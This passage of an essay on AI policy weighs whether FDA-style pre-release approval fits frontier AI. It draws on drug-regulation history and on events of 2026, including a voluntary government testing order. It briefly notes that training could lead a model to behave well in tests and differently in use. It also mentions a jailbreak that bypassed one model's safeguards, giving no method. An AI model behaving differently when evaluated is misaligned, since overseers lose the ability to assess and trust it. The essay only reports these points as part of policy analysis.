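Critics point to recent refusals. A May 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, repeats a claim that a melanoma treatment from the company Replimune could save 2,500 lives a year. That figure depends on the treatment working, which is what the FDA has to decide. If the refusal was a Type II error, the case also shows that such errors can be visible, since the drug and the company that wants to sell it are both publicly known.

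Delay costs the most in an emergency. Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in covid vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though the FDA had sped up its process, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute. Part of his argument is that while people waited for a vaccine, school districts closed schools without having to show that this was safe or effective, though vaccine makers had to show both. The estimate has the benefit of hindsight, because in early 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. It is also a poor guide to the cost of delaying ordinary drugs, few of which are worth nearly as much.

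### What required trials teach

The FDA's defenders reply that the agency makes companies find out how good their drugs are, in addition to choosing between drugs of known quality. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours stronger regulation of AI, argues that the FDA has expanded public knowledge of how drugs work by requiring companies to pay for research and document it.

Seidman explains why a free market might not produce this knowledge. Doctors depend on drug companies for information, and the companies have less reason to be accurate when doctors cannot check what they are told. In Latin America, where the rules were looser, companies generally made bolder claims for their drugs than in the United States and said less about the dangers. The FDA found many ineffective products among older drugs, which supports his view.

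This reply also makes the deaths in the invisible graveyard hard to count. Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist quoted by Econlib in 2021, gives the example of babies who could not digest food and had to be fed through a vein. He says that the approved fluid contained too little fish oil, and that researchers identified the problem in the 1990s, but the FDA did not approve a better fluid until 2018 and babies died in the meantime. A reader who looked into the case said he would bet against fish oil in a large randomised trial. If he is right, the delay killed far fewer babies than Alexander thinks, but it is hard to know without such a trial.

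Tabarrok accepts that the FDA provides useful information, but says it could do so without banning anything. It could publish ratings, as *Consumer Reports* does for household goods, and leave the choice to doctors and patients. He cites his research on off-label prescribing, the use of approved drugs for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, as a sign that doctors choose fairly well.

His proposal depends on whether companies would still run good trials if they could sell their drugs first. The same Econlib reader doubted they would, because few patients would accept a 50 percent chance of a placebo when they could buy the drug.

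### Delaying an AI model

Tabarrok's post is about drugs, but others have applied its argument to AI. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, did so in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the newsletter Out of Control. He was responding to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who said in 2026 that the government might hold back advanced models until they were "proven safe". Chilson argues that delaying a frontier AI model could do more harm than delaying a treatment. A drug treats particular diseases, but a general-purpose model can help doctors read scans, chemists discover drugs and companies find security flaws, so a delay could slow progress across the economy.

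Chilson contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. The comparison exaggerates the likely delay, because the drug figure includes all the laboratory work and trials. The testing programme that President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary and lasts 30 days, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. That is 7 to 10 percent of the lifespan Chilson gives for a model. People could also keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the improvement.

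But agencies can miss deadlines, as the FDA did with its 180-day limit. The GAO found that by May 1979 the agency had approved 69 applications from 1975. Only one had taken less than six months, and the average was about 20 months.

An AI regulator might face different incentives from the FDA's. The few large companies that build frontier models would complain loudly about any delay, while a cyberattack could be hard to trace to the model that helped the attacker. If a delay kept a model from discovering a drug, the patients it might have helped would be as invisible as those in Tabarrok's graveyard. But the regulator would probably be blamed more evenly for delays and harmful approvals than the FDA is.

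The main reply to Chilson is that a bad approval could do much more harm in AI. A dangerous drug mostly injures the people who take it, although thalidomide injured children who had no say. An AI model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who never used the model. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, lists "potentially transmissible" risks and deep uncertainty about the harms among the ways frontier AI fits the drug-approval model badly.

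A dangerous model may also be impossible to recall, depending on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* recounts that Anthropic shut down all access to a model in 2026 in response to government export controls. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can get all the copies back. Type I errors would then no longer correct themselves, and Klein and Tabarrok's reason for worrying more about Type II errors would not apply.

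A person can therefore think the FDA is too cautious about drugs and still consistently want the government to control the release of some AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a long-standing critic of the FDA, takes roughly this position. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, he supports government review before release if it covers only the leading companies' biggest models and follows formal procedures that are hard to abuse. He thinks such a system will eventually be necessary, and may be already. He also considers the drawbacks serious, because the public would get the benefits later, well-connected companies would get early access, and customers would have more reason to avoid American models. He reports that Ball opposes almost all regulation of technology but makes an exception for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Ball still objects strongly to letting the White House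 decide case by case.

Neither side can settle the matter with the expected-cost formula, because nobody has figures for frontier AI comparable to the national statistics on death and disability that Montazerhodjat and Lo had. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while those of a language model include dangers that nobody has thought of. Even a small chance that a model will cause a catastrophe could outweigh the harm of a month's delay, but that depends almost entirely on how small the chance is. It also depends on whether testing would catch the danger, since a review that cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones would cause the harm of delay without preventing any other harm.

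## Whether drug-style approval fits frontier AI

Drug regulators have unusually good conditions for finding out how dangerous a product is, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI regulators would have them too. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product before a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the company may take that step.

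Much of what people call an "FDA for AI" is not approval regulation. A rule that makes companies test their models and report the results doesn't qualify if they can release the models regardless. Carpenter and Ezell argue that mandatory testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would demand of itself, so the company tests more. Drug companies also make most of their money from new drugs, so even a successful company wants to be on good terms with the agency when it next applies.

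### What counts as the product

Every patient who takes an approved drug gets the same molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients. But an AI model can change after training. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on selected data) or connect it to software that helps it carry out longer tasks. Either change can make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell see no clear rule for when a changed model becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

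*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, suggests repeating a representative sample of the tests after each change to a model. This could work while the developer controls the model, but not once the developer has published the weights, because the regulator would not know who was changing them.

The regulator also has to decide which models to cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations of computation used in training. Training computation is easy to measure in advance, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A regulator could instead cover models based on what they can do, but it would have to test a model to find out whether the rules applied to it.

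### What tests can find

Drug trials work partly because regulators know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard measures of liver damage and can estimate how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do this for frontier AI. Some of the possible harms are known, but nobody can estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined.

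Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training might also lead a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, whereas a drug does not act differently because it is in a trial.

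Carpenter and Ezell say that perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval is the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Governments have since gained experience with testing. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. These evaluations show that a government can test models before release, but not that its tests catch the important dangers. Indicators are probably easiest to establish for narrow questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, because testers can watch it try.

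The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI regulators should consider benefits as well as harms, as the FDA does. But a drug's label makes claims that can be tested, while the makers of general-purpose models rarely make claims that specific. The institute therefore thinks FDA methods suit particular applications better than the models underneath them. The FDA already approves medical devices that contain AI. For the underlying models, the institute suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide. But approving applications one by one would do little about cyberattacks, since attackers can use a general-purpose model that nobody sold for hacking.

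### Harm to people who never use the product

A drug that fails its trials usually does no further harm once the company shelves it. A finished AI model can be stolen even if its developer never sells it, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether companies should need approval before a large training run. Other countries' rules also matter more for AI than for drugs, because a model from a loosely regulated country could hurt people anywhere. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging on this point, because Europe long had looser rules than the United States but eventually moved towards the American standard.

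Risk to bystanders does not by itself rule out drug-style approval. Vaccines can also carry risks that spread from person to person, and the United States introduced something like pre-market control of them in 1902, decades before it did so for drugs. With vaccines, though, specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs to look for.

*Certified Safe* argues that AI developers collect most of the rewards while the public bears much of the risk, so developers' own caution is likely to fall short. This strengthens the case for some kind of regulation, but approval at the point of sale may come too late, and approval in one country may not be enough.

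### Whether a regulator could do the job

The FDA gets a lot of help in regulating drugs. Companies must register a drug with it before testing the drug on people, hospitals and professional bodies oversee the trials, and insurers generally won't pay for unapproved products. An AI regulator would have little of this help. Carpenter and Ezell point to banking, another industry whose regulators can see much of what companies do, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Goldman reports that Congress, by comparison, approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand CAISI.

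Even the FDA has trouble overseeing a drug once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

An AI regulator would have some advantages, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and training takes so much computing power that data centre operators could report it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think approval regulation could become workable. They propose that governments first learn from lighter rules, such as registration, incident reports and standard tests. Drug regulation developed this way. The 1906 law only let the government act against drugs already on sale, and review before sale came a generation later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this plan has a weakness, since a society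 can't learn from a disaster if it doesn't recover.

### The case for a gate

Supporters of approval reply that companies won't develop good tests until they need them. The AI Now Institute argues that drug companies produced evidence about their products because they could not enter the market without it. It thinks fines have much less effect on large technology companies, which can budget for them. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, and it calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor.

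The 1962 law partly supports the institute's argument, because it stopped companies from relying on letters from satisfied doctors. But researchers already knew how to run controlled trials when the law required companies to run them. Many of the methods needed to evaluate frontier AI don't exist yet. An approval requirement might encourage companies to develop them, but it might also lead companies to produce paperwork that only looks like evidence.

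*Certified Safe* describes the most complete version of such a gate. It borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical federal agency would run its five stages.

1. While planning a model, the company tells the agency how much computation it will use. Models below 10^26 operations generally leave the process here.
2. The company applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are good enough.
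3. During training, the agency compares the model with the predictions and can order a pause if it is far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements and on experiments to test each one.
4. The company runs the experiments and argues that the model meets every requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats some of the experiments, ideally without telling the company which. If it is satisfied, it approves the model for specified uses.
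5. After release, the company keeps testing the model and reports incidents. The agency inspects the company and can withdraw approval.

The early stages address theft, which approval at the point of sale would miss. The scheme's weakness is that it leaves open much of what a model would have to pass, though it explains in detail how an agency would decide. Aviation has very exact requirements, such as that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* does not offer an equivalent list for AI, and it acknowledges that very specific requirements could give an illusion of safety.

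In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called for a simpler FDA-style system in which AI companies would have to convince a regulator before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory third-party testing that June. This testing would make companies supply evidence, but it would be approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense only if a bad result could stop a release.

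### The American attempt of 2026

The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett said that models should be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug", as Goldman reports.

The draft order that followed was much weaker. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked text that would have given the government 90 days' access to certain models before launch, but only if companies agreed. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the White House adviser David Sacks each spoke to him shortly beforehand, and he called off the signing. He said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead in AI.

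On 2 June the president signed an executive order nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The most important change cut the period of access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

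The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers, based on a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". This period can end before public release, when those partners get the model, though some news reports, including *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), describe it as 30 days before public release. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence.

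OpenAI said that week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Anthropic then released Fable, a version of Mythos with strict safeguards, and within days officials learned of a jailbreak that bypassed some of those safeguards. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to both models. Anthropic could not verify which of its users were foreign, so it took the models offline for everyone for more than two weeks.

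In late July, it was still unclear which models the review would cover and whether it was really voluntary, according to Hess (2026), *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The administration settled the details in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large AI companies had read it by then. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that this early access had largely excluded open-source developers, who let anyone download their models.

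### Approval without a law

On paper, none of this is approval regulation, because companies do not have to submit their models for testing and the order gives the government no power to refuse a release. But the government did stop a release, using export controls that nobody had expected it to use. Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". An earlier White House intervention over Mythos worked similarly. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that the government had no specific authority to block Mythos, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request but feared making a bad relationship worse.

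Dean Ball makes the comparison with drugs in his Hyperdimensional essay by imagining an America with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company develops a drug that cures a major cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one, so the company itself restricts sales. The government then offers drug companies a voluntary safety review, but the company skips it and releases the drug. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no drug regulation to an extreme form of it.

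Ball concludes that leading AI companies now need the government's explicit approval, whatever the order says. He wants Congress to pass a law that restrains both the companies and the government, but he does not ask for an FDA for AI. He cites the FDA as an example of how a law can restrain the government. The agency can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in its statute and must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to the courts. Ball would leave technical questions, such as how serious a jailbreak is, to competing private bodies under public supervision.

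Görgen adds that the FDA is a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules and publishes its evaluations, while intelligence agencies keep theirs secret by default. He was writing about the withdrawn draft, but the signed order kept the NSA's central role.

Many of these complaints are about the absence of law. Companies did not know the standard, the government did not publish its reasons, and it chose the penalty afterwards. A statute could fix all three problems, and both Ball and Londoño want Congress to pass one.

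Londoño also has objections that a statute would not remove. He thinks any agency that could hold back models would be slow, come under the influence of the companies it regulates, and punish firms the government dislikes. He accuses the FDA of ordering extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. The FDA's history gives him some support, since a single official was able to block heart drugs for years under the 1962 law. Large companies would probably keep an advantage too. Even the AI Now Institute, which admires much of what the FDA does, calls the agency a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition.

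A statute would not improve the tests either. Londoño reports that Anthropic says it tested Fable with government officials, who assured it the model was safe. Another company then reported the jailbreak. The formal programme did not yet exist, and the case differs from Ball's story, in which the company skips the review. If Anthropic's account is right, government testers missed a weakness that an outsider found within days, and an agency with full legal powers could have missed it too.

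Some of the secrecy would probably remain as well. Congress could require the government to publish its standards and its reasons for refusing a model. The government would be less likely to publish the hacking tests, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. The public would then learn less from AI reviews than doctors learn from drug trials.
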